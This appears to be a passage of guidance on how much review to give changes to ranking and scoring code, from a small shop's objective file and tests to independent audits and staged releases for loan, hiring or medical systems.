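A small shop can get most of the benefit from an objective file, a few counterfactual tests and a comparison of results for old searches before it releases a new ranking. These might take a day to set up and little time afterwards. The owner can look through the shop after each large change and have the assistant list any choices that affect the file. If one person does everything, approval rules add no second opinion, but a failing test can still make that person stop and check. Comparing models from several companies is probably worthwhile only when the shop first designs its ranking.

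A system that decides who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment needs much more review, because the people it harms may never learn that a weight changed. Someone who didn't write the code should own its scoring rules, and its tests should vary many attributes across real records. Independent models should write competing versions, and people outside the team should audit the result. The company should release changes gradually, keep the old version ready and measure outcomes for the people affected as well as for itself. If the code trains another model, most of these checks have to happen before training.

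A person needn't examine every edit with the same care. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners recommending human approval for important changes and automated checks for routine ones, because reviewing everything causes delays. This protects an objective only if a change to a weight counts as important, even when it is one character long.
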